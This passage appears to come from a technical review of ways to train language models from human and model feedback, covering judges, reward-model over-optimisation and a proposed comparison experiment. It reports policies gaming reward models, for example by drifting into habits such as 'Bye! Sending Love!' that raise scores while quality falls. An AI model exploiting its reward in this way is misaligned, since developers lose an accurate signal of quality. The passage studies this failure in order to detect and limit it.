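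2. The developer uses these assessments to build or update a judge.
3. The policy trains against the judge, with a method close to GRPO.
4. Training stops after a fixed number of steps, or when a check shows that the expert's scores have fallen. The developer then returns to step 1 with new answers.

The expert was a language model instead of a person, and the judge and the policy started as the same model. In one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,000-word short stories on topics of one to five words, and Claude Opus 4.1, a much stronger model from Anthropic, assessed them. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 read a proposal for research on AI alignment and wrote a 1,000-word plan for the best first experiment. Claude Opus 4.5 assessed the plans for soundness and choice of experiment.

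Ye and Benton needed a standard for success, so they also trained each policy directly on the expert's scores, using on the order of 100,000 scored answers. This raised the average score by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans. They then measured every other method by the share of this improvement that it achieved:

performance gap recovered = (score after training − starting score) / (score after direct expert scoring − starting score)

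A method that recovers 80% of the gap for stories therefore gains about 31 points, and one that recovers 35% gains about 14. For research plans, recovering 35% gains only about 6 points. Recovering 100% doesn't mean the policy is as good as it could be, because direct training eventually made the policy's answers nearly identical, and Ye and Benton chose when to stop it.

### Putting the feedback in the judge's prompt

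Training against the judge without updating it recovered 8% of the gap for stories and 39% for research plans before over-optimisation set in. Changing the judge's instructions was the least resource-intensive way to improve it. The expert model read ten answers, along with its own and the judge's assessments of each, and wrote a scoring guide to correct the judge's mistakes. For stories, Ye and Benton generated 20 guides at a time, kept the three whose scores agreed best with the expert's on 800 other stories, and averaged the scores from those three. They then trained the policy, and after every 50 steps the expert assessed about 100 new stories.

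For stories, this recovered up to 35% of the gap using about 3,000 assessments, roughly a fiftieth as many as direct scoring used. Most of the assessments went into choosing guides and checking for over-optimisation. The score rose little after the first update, no matter how many guides followed. For research plans, the guides also recovered about 35% of the gap, slightly less than using the judge without them.

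Complete examples of the expert's assessments worked less well. When Ye and Benton put five of them in the prompt, the judge agreed closely with the expert at first, but the policy over-optimised against it sooner than against a judge given a guide. Choosing two examples for each story topic recovered about 35% with around 5,000 assessments, but this didn't help with research plans.

They also tried to get more from each assessment by selecting answers on which the judge's scores varied most or differed most from the expert's. Neither method improved the judge more than picking answers at random.

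### Fine-tuning the judge

Fine-tuning the judge to reproduce the expert's whole assessment, from the feedback to the final score, worked much better.

| Task and amount of data | First batch of assessments | Training steps between updates | New assessments per update | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, heavy | 20,000 | 800 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Stories, light | 9,000 | 500 | 4,500 | About 80% |
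| Stories, ultra-light | 3,000 | 500 | 1,500 | About 80% |
| Research plans, heavy | 6,000 | 250 | 3,000 | 100% |
| Research plans, light | 3,000 | 250 | 1,500 | 100% |

For stories, full recovery took a third as many assessments as direct scoring, and 80% recovery took as few as a twentieth. For research plans, a tenth was enough for full recovery. The story runs with fewer assessments fell short of full recovery mainly because training became unstable in later rounds, which better settings might prevent.

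The first batch of assessments has to be large, because fine-tuning on a small number made the judge agree with the expert less than it had before training, and only thousands of examples reversed the drop. If a person took ten minutes to read and assess each story, the smallest first batch in the table would take 500 hours.

A further experiment shows that the later batches matter because they teach the judge to score the kind of story that training produces. Ye and Benton froze the judges from successive rounds and used each to train a new policy from scratch. All the judges agreed with the expert about equally well on the untrained policy's stories. But training against the first judge, which had learned only from such stories, did not recover the whole gap, while training against the second- and third-round judges did.

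### Feedback compared with scores

Ye and Benton also trained a judge to predict the expert's scores directly as numbers, without the written feedback. It learned from as much data as the judge in the heavy story run, yet the policy over-optimised against it within 200 steps in every round. Each update restored the judge's agreement with the expert, but the agreement then collapsed again.

Another judge learned from the feedback without the scores, using context distillation. This method resembles the self-distillation of a policy, except that the judge is both teacher and student. The judge reads a story with the expert's feedback and writes its own assessment and score. The developer discards any assessment that mentions the feedback, then fine-tunes the judge to write the remaining ones from the story alone. In the ibuprofen example, the judge would read the reviewer's comment, explain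 in its own words that the answer wrongly calls the combination safe, and give the answer a low score. Fine-tuning would then teach it to produce that assessment without the comment.

This judge recovered about 80% of the gap. A judge that had also seen the expert's scores during context distillation did equally well, as did one that imitated the expert's full assessments of the same number of stories. The missing scores probably mattered little because GRPO depends only on how answers to the same prompt compare, and detailed feedback usually makes clear which answers are better.

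The policy improved for much longer against the feedback-only judge, which started with 3,000 stories, than against the judge that started with 20,000 scores. This is a good reason for anyone who already pays experts to score answers to ask for written feedback as well.

The comparison between the two judges doesn't prove that the content of the feedback made the difference, because one judge wrote an assessment before its score and the other gave a score directly. Separating the two effects would require a judge that writes assessments but learns only from the expert's scores, for example through reinforcement learning. The results of *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* suggest that written reasoning alone wouldn't have been enough, since judges that reasoned often gave worse results in online training. But those experiments used different tasks and training methods, so the question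 remains open.

Imitating the expert's assessments worked here, whereas imitating human comments worked poorly in Li and colleagues' EnGRICH experiments. This may be because Claude discussed a story's strengths and weaknesses at length in its assessments and then reasoned about the score, so the judge could learn the steps that a reviewer's comment usually leaves out. Context distillation may therefore suit human comments better, since the judge supplies the intermediate reasoning itself.

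### Measuring agreement during training

To track the judge, Ye and Benton measured whether it and the expert preferred the same answers to a given prompt. The measure is the correlation between the judge's advantages (each answer's score minus the average for its prompt) and the expert's, averaged over prompts:

ρ = average over prompts of [ mean(A_expert · A_judge) / (σ_expert · σ_judge) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the advantages. Suppose four answers to the ibuprofen question receive these scores.

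| Answer | Expert's score | Judge's score | Expert's advantage | Judge's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls the combination safe | 30 | 40 | −25 | −20 |
| Gives a vague warning in friendly language | 50 | 70 | −5 | 10 |
| Gives the right warning in a muddled paragraph | 60 | 50 | 5 | −10 |
| Gives the right warning clearly | 80 | 80 | 25 | 20 |

The products of the advantages average 225 and the standard deviations are 18.0 and 15.8, so the correlation is 0.79. The judge ranks the best and worst answers correctly but swaps the middle two.

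Comparing answers to the same prompt matters because scores can be correlated for irrelevant reasons. If the judge and the expert both scored stories about the sea higher, their raw scores would be correlated even if they disagreed about which sea story was best.

The measure follows from a simple approximation. If one small training step changes the probability of each answer in proportion to the judge's advantage, the expert's average score changes by

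Δ(expert's score) ≈ η · average of (R_expert · A_judge)

where η is the size of the step and R_expert is the expert's score. A positive correlation should therefore mean that training against the judge improves the answers.

In practice, the expert's score sometimes fell while the correlation was still positive, and the approximation nearly always predicted improvement even then. Ye and Benton suggest that quality can collapse more suddenly than it improves, for example when stories become incoherent or far too long. The correlation also describes only the answers measured, so it can't show how quickly agreement will fall as the policy changes. The judges with example assessments in their prompts started with high correlations but still failed early.

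The measure also needs around 1,000 expert scores for a clean estimate. It is best for choosing between judges built in the same way. A developer who uses it to decide how long to train may stop too late.

### What the experiments leave open

Using a language model as the expert made these experiments affordable, but it also made them easier than the real task. When the expert reassessed a story, its scores varied by only 4 to 5 points. Human reviewers differ in taste and knowledge, and their comments are much shorter. The same Claude model supplied the feedback and measured the result. If it overrated a certain kind of story, both the judge and the policy could learn that preference, which would raise the performance gap recovered.

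Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice on two tasks, and runs with identical data differed noticeably. The large differences, such as 35% against 80% for stories, are probably real, but smaller ones may not be.

The study did not fine-tune the policy on stories revised to meet the feedback. It compares ways of building a judge, so it can't show whether comments are more effective when used for reward modelling than for supervised fine-tuning. The closest comparison was a method that used feedback to rewrite the policy's instructions without any training. It recovered none of the gap for stories and 25% for research plans.

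### Judges that learned from people

Judges trained on human preferences can fail in the same way. Baldo and colleagues trained their policies for 200 steps and tested them on separate benchmarks, MindEval for counselling and EQ-Bench for creative writing. They also tried to correct the problem by having a language model read 32 of the policy's answers every five steps and look for bad habits that the reward model seemed to favour. The language model could add one habit to a list each time, and each listed habit that appeared in an answer then lowered that answer's reward by 0.5.

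| Task and reward | Best result during training | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the model was optimised against the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising while results on both benchmarks fell. Language models judged the benchmarks, so psychologists and readers might judge that the decline began at a different point.

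Baldo and colleagues then tried to repair the counselling reward model by adding about 15,000 training pairs in which the preferred reply avoided the habits they had found. The model's accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy exploited the new version through mostly different habits. No psychologist labelled the added pairs, and the researchers chose the preferred replies partly by the old reward model's scores. The result shows that fixing known faults isn't enough, but the researchers didn't test updating the reward model with new human judgements.

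*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays characters in chats on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Reward models learned from annotators' choices between responses. The reward model scored version 12's responses higher than the previous version's on 70.7% of prompts from users, above the usual 50 to 65%, but on only 43.7% of prompts from internal testing. Meta was optimising for engagement, which is a poor measure of whether a chatbot is good for people. Despite version 12's high win rate on user prompts, engagement per active user fell by 2.9% in a seven-day live trial.

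The same project shows reward models going out of date. One trained on data up to September 2024 picked the annotators' choice in 72.5% of that month's pairs from existing conversations, but in only 56 to 58% of pairs from the next three batches. On pairs from annotators' own chats with the language model, the reward model's accuracy fell from 60.8% to between 50% and 51%, no better than guessing. A reward model trained on all the data up to December reached 74.2% on existing conversations and 66.9% on annotators' own chats in the newest batch, and did as well as before on older batches. The prompts changed along with the policy, so over-optimisation explains only part of the decline.

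Optimising against a reward model can also produce bad habits even when the model predicts people's reactions accurately. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), another team at Meta trained a reward model to predict when users would react to a message with a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its scores correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts. Strong optimisation raised that rate by 28%, but the chatbot also began to end conversations with phrases such as "Bye! Sending Love!", and its helpfulness score fell. The prediction held up, and the fault was in choosing hearts as the target. A user could have written that the farewell was out of place, which a count of hearts can't show.

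These reward models learned from choices or reactions, so their results don't show whether learning from human comments would delay over-optimisation. The RM-NLHF and EnGRICH judges learned from human comments, but Li and colleagues trained their policies for only 100 steps, which may be too few for over-optimisation to appear.

### When to stop and when to collect new comments

A developer should have reviewers score new answers at regular intervals, even when the judge's scores look good. If the judge is untrained or relies on a scoring guide, checks every 50 to 100 steps are reasonable, because over-optimisation can begin within a few hundred steps. Checks can probably be less frequent if the judge was fine-tuned on thousands of comments. The right interval also depends on the learning rate and batch size, so the first run on a new task needs frequent checks.

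Scoring about 100 answers per check will reveal a large decline but not a small one. If the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the difference between two averages of 100 answers has a standard error of 1.4 points, so a drop of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Using the same prompts and reviewers each time makes smaller drops detectable. The developer should save the policy at every check and stop training once the reviewers' scores level off, without waiting for a clear fall.

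Developers can spot some warning signs without using reviewers' time. Nie and colleagues now keep the reward model's preference for a new version below 65%, and ideally around 60%. That limit is based mainly on one failed version, so other developers should set their own. Nie and colleagues also treat a wide gap between results on user prompts and internal prompts as a warning. If answers suddenly get longer, or many more of them start the same way, that is another reason to call in reviewers early.

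New comments should cover a random sample of the latest policy's answers. In Ye and Benton's fine-tuning runs, each new batch was half the size of the first, which is a sensible starting point. Reviewers should also see some answers to different prompts side by side so that they can spot repeated habits. For example, a psychologist has no reason to object to a single reply that begins with "Okay", but will notice the habit after reading 30 of them.

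The developer should then retrain the judge on the old and new comments together. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared ways of repeating the process, using small models and a simulated reviewer, and found that keeping all the earlier data worked best. Over-optimised policies rarely recovered, even with a better reward model, so restarting from the original policy each round was safer than continuing from the current one. Ye and Benton continued from the current policy and still did well with fine-tuned judges. It therefore seems reasonable to continue while the reviewers' scores hold up, and to go back to an earlier saved version once they drop.

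The rounds should end when new comments no longer improve the policy. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments, most methods gained little after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

Average scores can hide rare but dangerous errors. If one in 100 answers about ibuprofen starts to call a risky combination safe and its score drops from 80 to 0, the average falls by only 0.8 points. Developers should count such errors separately and stop training if the count rises, even if the average is improving.

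## Testing which route captures the reviewers' judgement better

A fair test would be to train one policy by each route on the same human comments, then ask people which policy answers better. No published experiment seems to have done this. Text2Grad came closest, using the same comments on Reddit summaries for both routes, but it scored the results by word overlap with human-written summaries. Other studies give indirect evidence, using edits, preferences or example answers instead of comments.

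### What an edited draft can teach

People who use a writing assistant often correct its draft before sending it. Each correction gives a developer three kinds of training data. The edited text is a target for SFT, the edited and original versions form a preference pair, and the amount of editing is a number that a reward model can learn to predict. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, analysed what a policy can learn from each.

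The success of SFT depends on how thoroughly people edit. Under the researchers' assumptions,

distance from ideal after editing ≤ (1 − γ) × distance before editing

where γ is the lowest probability that a user turns a draft straight into the ideal response. If γ is 0.75, editing removes at least three-quarters of the distance. If it is 0.1, editing may remove only a tenth. A policy that imitates the edits inherits the remaining distance, however many edits it sees.

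Preference learning can train a policy to give better responses than the partly edited ones it learns from, because it requires only that each edited version be better than the original. But it needs pairs that cover the kinds of response the trained policy might give. Reinforcement learning against a predicted penalty works best when the penalty is simple to predict and the starting policy already gives good responses fairly often.

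The researchers tested this on emails and summaries drafted by Llama 3.1 8B. Qwen3-32B simulated users with hidden preferences, such as a professional greeting. A thorough user edited the drafts to meet every preference, while a partial user edited for only some. The trained policies then wrote 200 new texts for the thorough user. The table shows the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

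| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| SFT on the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO on the pairs | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| SFT and DPO losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choice among the three trained policies during use | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

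As the theory predicts, SFT on summaries helped a lot when the edits were thorough and hardly at all when they were partial. DPO did worse than no training in one case, and its policies tended to repeat themselves until the researchers cut the text off. Adding the two losses worked far better than either alone on summaries, but no better than DPO on emails. The last row comes from an algorithm that tries each policy and increasingly uses the one that has needed the least editing. It was never the best method, but its largest shortfall from the best was slightly smaller than any other method's.

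Misra and colleagues analysed reinforcement learning but didn't run it, because it was hard to implement. Their results therefore compare two ways of training the policy directly and leave out the reward model.

For the revise-and-imitate approach, edits are a fairly good substitute for comments, since each comment is turned into a revision before training. A reviewer who mentions two faults out of five resembles the partial user, and SFT on the resulting revisions will likewise teach only some of the corrections. Edits are a poor substitute on the reward route. Changing "yes" to "no" in the ibuprofen answer is a one-word edit, while moving a twelve-word sentence about the pharmacist to the top takes about 24 word edits (twelve deletions and twelve insertions). A reward model that learned from these counts would treat the misplaced sentence as the worse fault, whereas a reviewer can say in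 a comment which fault is dangerous.

*RLSR* (Wang, Wong and Belkin, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning on the same prompts and example answers. In SFT, the model learned to imitate the example answer. In reinforcement learning, it wrote eight answers to each prompt and received a higher reward for answers closer in meaning to the example. On AlpacaEval, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model won 21.0% of comparisons after SFT, 26.3% after reinforcement learning and 30.7% after one followed by the other. However, in runs on a second dataset, the model's score on maths problems fell from 25.0 to 20.0 with SFT and to 17.4 with both, but only to 24.3 with reinforcement learning alone. The reward came from a fixed measure of similarity, so these results are only weak evidence about how well a reward model trained on reviewers' feedback would work.

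### Why judging may be easier to learn than writing

Training a policy with a reward model often works better than training it directly on the same preferences. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) investigates why. The result is puzzling because the reward model learns from the reviewers' judgements and the policy learns from the reward model, and each step can lose information about what the reviewers want but can't add any.

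Researchers trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarise Reddit posts. The policy and the reward model started from the same checkpoint and learned from the same preferences. One version of the policy learned from those preferences through DPO. In the other version, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, the reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the policy to prefer the top one to the bottom one. With GPT-4o as the judge, the second version's win rate was roughly 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed about the same when the researchers used smaller fractions of the data.

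The researchers then tested several explanations. Nearly tripling the number of prompts for the second version barely improved it, so the benefit didn't come just from practice on more text. The advantage also remained when all the preference data came from a single model. The results best fitted the explanation that a good summary is easier to recognise than to write. If so, the reward model can learn a fairly simple rule from limited data, and the policy only has to search among the ways of writing that satisfy it.

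This explanation implies that the advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing, and it did. For two-word summaries, the reward model added about one point. It added nothing when the goal was word overlap with a reference summary, because a judge that knows the reference well enough to score against it could simply write it out. (Text2Grad's lead over imitation on that same measure therefore needs another explanation, such as its labels on individual phrases.)

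Comments may shrink the reward model's advantage, because they often name the change to make. How much they shrink it probably depends on the fault. If a model can check for a warning about taking ibuprofen with blood pressure drugs, it can write the warning just as easily, so a reward model should add little. A weak ending to a story is easier to notice than to fix, so a reward model should help more. Swamy and colleagues trained only on preferences, so their results don't test this prediction.

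### Separating the reward model from reinforcement learning

Comparisons of SFT with reinforcement learning usually add a reward model and change the training method at the same time. *SuperHF* (Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues, 2023) kept the reward model but replaced reinforcement learning with SFT. The policy, based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, generated several answers to each prompt, for example 16. SFT then trained the policy on the answer that the reward model scored highest, with a KL penalty to keep the policy close to the original model. The updated policy generated the next batch of answers.

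Starting from a version of LLaMA that already followed instructions, SuperHF scored higher on a held-out reward model than PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm then in common use. It was also far more stable. When the researchers varied the settings, the reward rose in 85% of SuperHF runs and 15% of PPO runs, and 37% of the PPO runs diverged. Each SuperHF run took about six times as long as a PPO run, though the team had spent months tuning PPO. So developers can get much of the benefit of a reward model through supervised training.

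The same study gives weaker evidence that the reward model was useful. As a baseline, the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on the preferred answers from the reward model's training data. GPT-4 gave the best SuperHF model the highest overall rating of eight models, but in direct comparisons it preferred the baseline to that model. Its preferences formed a cycle, which is one reason to use human judges in a new experiment.

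### Forgetting and generalisation

Either route can damage abilities that the reviewers' comments don't mention. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) trained models on one task and measured the average drop in performance on others.

| Llama 3.1 8B trained on | SFT: gain on the task | SFT: loss elsewhere | GRPO: gain on the task | GRPO: loss elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
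| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

GRPO forgot less than SFT mainly because it trains on the policy's own current answers, whereas a larger Llama model had written the SFT answers. When the researchers gave SFT fresh, correct answers from the policy at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. Removing GRPO's KL penalty made little difference in most cases, so the penalty doesn't explain why GRPO forgot less.

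Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, similarly found that SFT on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning preserved old abilities as well as reinforcement learning itself. In a small image task, SFT on targets chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting. They argue that forgetting depends on how far training moves the policy from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, although Chen and colleagues found exceptions.

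This is mildly encouraging for SFT on revisions, which keep much of the policy's own wording, but developers still need to measure the effect. In the ILF experiment, fine-tuning on revisions moved GPT-3 further from its starting point than fine-tuning on human summaries did, perhaps because a different model had written the drafts.

The length of training can also reverse a result. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on about 20,000 worked maths solutions. After one pass, its other skills had improved little or declined. After eight passes, most were better than before training. Repetition helped more than variety when the number of steps was equal. The model scored 59.9% on graduate-level science questions after eight passes over 2,500 solutions, compared with 46.8% after one pass over 20,000. The longer training also made the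 model more likely to answer harmful requests.

*RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) describes the opposite course on an arithmetic task, where performance on unfamiliar problems peaked early in SFT and then fell. So a comparison that tests each route only once, after an arbitrary number of training steps, could favour either. Reinforcement learning can also have side effects. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) cites evidence that it can narrow the range of a model's behaviour.

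### Designing the missing experiment

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) is a good template for the supervised half of the test. It trained small models to shop online and handle customer requests. A stronger model marked the wrong steps in their attempts, explained each error and gave the right action. The study then varied only what the small models learned to produce. Explanation plus correction beat correction alone in all eight settings, by 8.4 points on average, though one setting gained 27 points and the other seven averaged 5.6. Explanation alone beat a correction in the same format by 5.0 points.

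Those agents didn't write explanations while acting. This may be why comments helped them, while the GPT-3 summariser that had to write a comment before each revision got worse. But the critic was a language model that could see the right actions, and removing that information lowered success by 7.5 points. An experiment on human judgement would need human comments and a reward model.

Suppose a developer takes 2,000 prompts and has the policy write two responses to each. Three reviewers read every pair, comment on each response and then state a preference. Pharmacists review the answers to questions about medicines, and other specialists review those in their own fields. This produces 12,000 comments and 6,000 preferences, and takes 1,000 hours at five minutes per comment. The developer then trains five versions of the policy.

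| Version | What happens to the comments | How the policy learns |
|---|---|---|
| Revisions | A model rewrites each response to meet them | SFT on the revision |
| Self-distillation | They go into the teacher's prompt | The student matches the teacher's predictions |
| Labels | A model turns them into yes-or-no labels for a reward model | GRPO |
| Reasons | A judge earns rewards for matching them as well as the preference | GRPO |
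| Combined | Both the revisions and the reasons judge use them | SFT, then GRPO |

The same model should do all the rewriting, labelling and matching, because otherwise one version may improve only because a stronger model prepared its data. The computing budget should cover everything from writing revisions to training the judge, and each version should get the same number of tuning runs. Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, matched the amount of text their methods generated. GRPO generated eight answers per question and self-distillation generated one, so GRPO covered an eighth as many questions per step.

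All versions should also have access to a pool of prompts without comments. A judge can score new answers to these prompts, but the version trained on revisions can use them only if another model learns to write comments. Without the pool, the test would leave out the reward route's main practical advantage.

The first comparison should use a single round of comments, because the trained policies will write different answers and a second round would give each version different comments. A single round puts self-distillation and the judges at some disadvantage, since both work best with comments on the policy's latest answers. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* shows how much judges can gain from updates, so a follow-up should give every version a second round of equal size.

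Two extra runs would separate the effect of the choice of model from that of the training method. The first uses SFT to train the policy on the answers that the reasons judge rates highest, as in SuperHF. If it performs as well as GRPO, the gain comes from the judge rather than from reinforcement learning. The second trains the policy to prefer each revision to its original, as CH-Wang and colleagues did.

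### Controls

Each of the four single-route versions needs a control without comments. In these controls, the rewriting model improves responses without seeing any comments, the self-distillation teacher sees only a request for a better answer, and the reward models learn from preferences alone. ILF's experiments did not include fine-tuning on rewrites made without comments.

In a second set of controls, the developer swaps real comments between responses on similar topics and leaves the preferences unchanged. A comment about a missing drug warning might then go with an answer about sleep. If training works as well as it does with correctly matched comments, the policy or judge has learned general lessons, such as "mention risks", and the match between comment and response added nothing.

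These controls matter because meaningless feedback can produce large gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) recounts an experiment in which random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse. One possible reason is that the Qwen model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each problem, it could complete 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. Researchers disagree about the cause, and *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards did harm or did not help consistently. The developer should therefore repeat the comparison with base models from two families and test them on newly written prompts.

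### What to measure

The main measure is which answers reviewers prefer. These should be new reviewers, because a policy may have learned the personal tastes of those who wrote the training comments. They see two answers in random order, without knowing which policy produced each, and have time to check facts. For medical questions, they need the same expertise as the original reviewers.

A general preference can miss the faults the reviewers commented on, so the second measure is how often those faults recur. For each fault, the developer writes new prompts that could bring it out again. For the ibuprofen comment, these would be a reworded question about ibuprofen, a question about naproxen and one about another risky combination of drugs. Specialists then mark whether each answer repeats the fault.

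reduction = 1 − (recurrence after training / recurrence before training)

If the untrained policy gives false reassurance on 40% of these prompts and the trained one on 12%, the relative reduction is 70%. Some prompts should also test for overcorrection. For example, a person who takes no other medicine and asks about ibuprofen doesn't need an answer that is mostly about blood pressure drugs.

The third measure is whether minority objections survive. A minority objection is a fault that only one of the three reviewers named and that an outside specialist confirms is real without knowing how many reviewers named it.

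survival = reduction in minority faults / reduction in faults that all three reviewers named

A policy that cuts widely noticed faults by 60% and faults noticed by only a minority of reviewers by 15% has a survival of 0.25 (15/60). The labels version will probably have the lowest survival, since NVIDIA's consensus filter deletes most minority objections before training. Running that version with and without the filter would show whether the labels or the filter causes the low score.

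To measure decline under longer training, the developer continues each run to four times its planned length and has reviewers score answers from five or more checkpoints. The decline is the best average score minus the last one. The developer should also test these checkpoints for safety and for skills that the comments didn't cover. The other measures should use each version's best checkpoint. In Kara and Ersoy's experiment, average accuracy peaked after 30 steps with GRPO and after 50 with self-distillation on critiques. They chose these checkpoints on the same 30 problems they used for the final results, which tends to inflate the scores. Choosing checkpoints on a separate set of prompts avoids this.

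The last measure is cost per comment:

cost per comment = (reviewers' pay + computing + checking) / number of comments

Suppose, using invented but plausible figures, that reviewers spend 1,000 hours on 12,000 comments at $60 an hour, which costs $60,000. If SFT needs $3,000 of computing and the reward route $15,000, the totals before checking are $5.25 and $6.25 per comment. Reviewers' time accounts for most of the cost of both routes, so if the reward route needed half as many comments, the $30,000 saved would more than cover its extra $12,000 of computing. Repeating the main runs with 3,000 and 6,000 comments would show whether either route works as well with fewer.

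### How many comparisons are enough

Suppose one version would win 55% of comparisons with another if reviewers could judge every possible prompt. To have an 80% chance of telling this from an even contest, at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs

n = [1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.55 · 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)² ≈ 780

comparisons. The number depends heavily on the size of the gap. A 60% win rate needs only about 190 comparisons, and a 52% win rate about 4,900.

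The 780 comparisons should use 780 different prompts. Three opinions on each of 260 prompts would provide less information, because reviewers of the same two answers tend to agree. If the correlation between their choices is 0.4, those 780 opinions provide as much information as about 430 independent ones. If a fifth of the comparisons end in a tie and the developer leaves them out, the experiment needs 975 comparisons to leave 780.

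Five versions form ten pairs, and testing all ten makes a false positive more likely. A standard correction, which divides the 5% significance level by ten, raises the requirement to about 1,330 comparisons per pair, or 13,300 in total. Naming one pair in advance as the main test, such as revisions against reasons, and treating the others as exploratory requires fewer comparisons.

The formula also does not account for differences between training runs on the same data. If the true win rate varies by 3 points from one pair of runs to the next, and the developer spreads the 780 comparisons over three pairs, the chance of detecting a 5-point advantage falls from 80% to about 50%. Three runs per version are therefore a minimum, and a small difference between two single runs is weak evidence that one version is better.

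### What each result would favour

The developer should write down the decision rules before seeing any results. A reduction in dangerous errors should take priority over a small lead in general preference, because most of the test prompts won't involve danger. Several of these results could occur together, particularly if the routes correct different kinds of fault.

| Result | Route it would favour |
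|---|---|
| Revisions win or tie on preference, and named faults recur least | Supervised route, with SFT on revisions |
| Self-distillation ties with revisions on preference but prevents more faults on new prompts | Supervised route, with self-distillation |
| The reasons judge produces the preferred policy, which holds up under longer training | Reward route, with a judge trained on reasons |
| Labels do as well as reasons, including on minority objections | Reward route, with labels, which make scoring cheaper |
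| The reasons version leads early but later falls below revisions | Reward route with early stopping and new comments; supervised route if new comments are unaffordable |
| SFT on the judge's favourite answers matches GRPO | Reward model, but with supervised training of the policy |
| Revisions correct more factual errors, and the reasons judge improves structure and style more | Both, with each comment sent to the route that suits it |
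| The combined version beats every single route at the same total cost | Both, with SFT on revisions first and the judge second |
| The combined version wins on preference but loses more of its old skills | Both only if fresh revisions of the policy's own answers remove the loss; otherwise the better single route |
| Versions trained with comments do no better than their controls without comments | Neither; preferences alone are cheaper |
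| Swapped comments work as well as matched ones | Neither; a short written guide may replace most comments |
| The winner changes with the base model | No general choice; each developer needs a smaller test on its own model |
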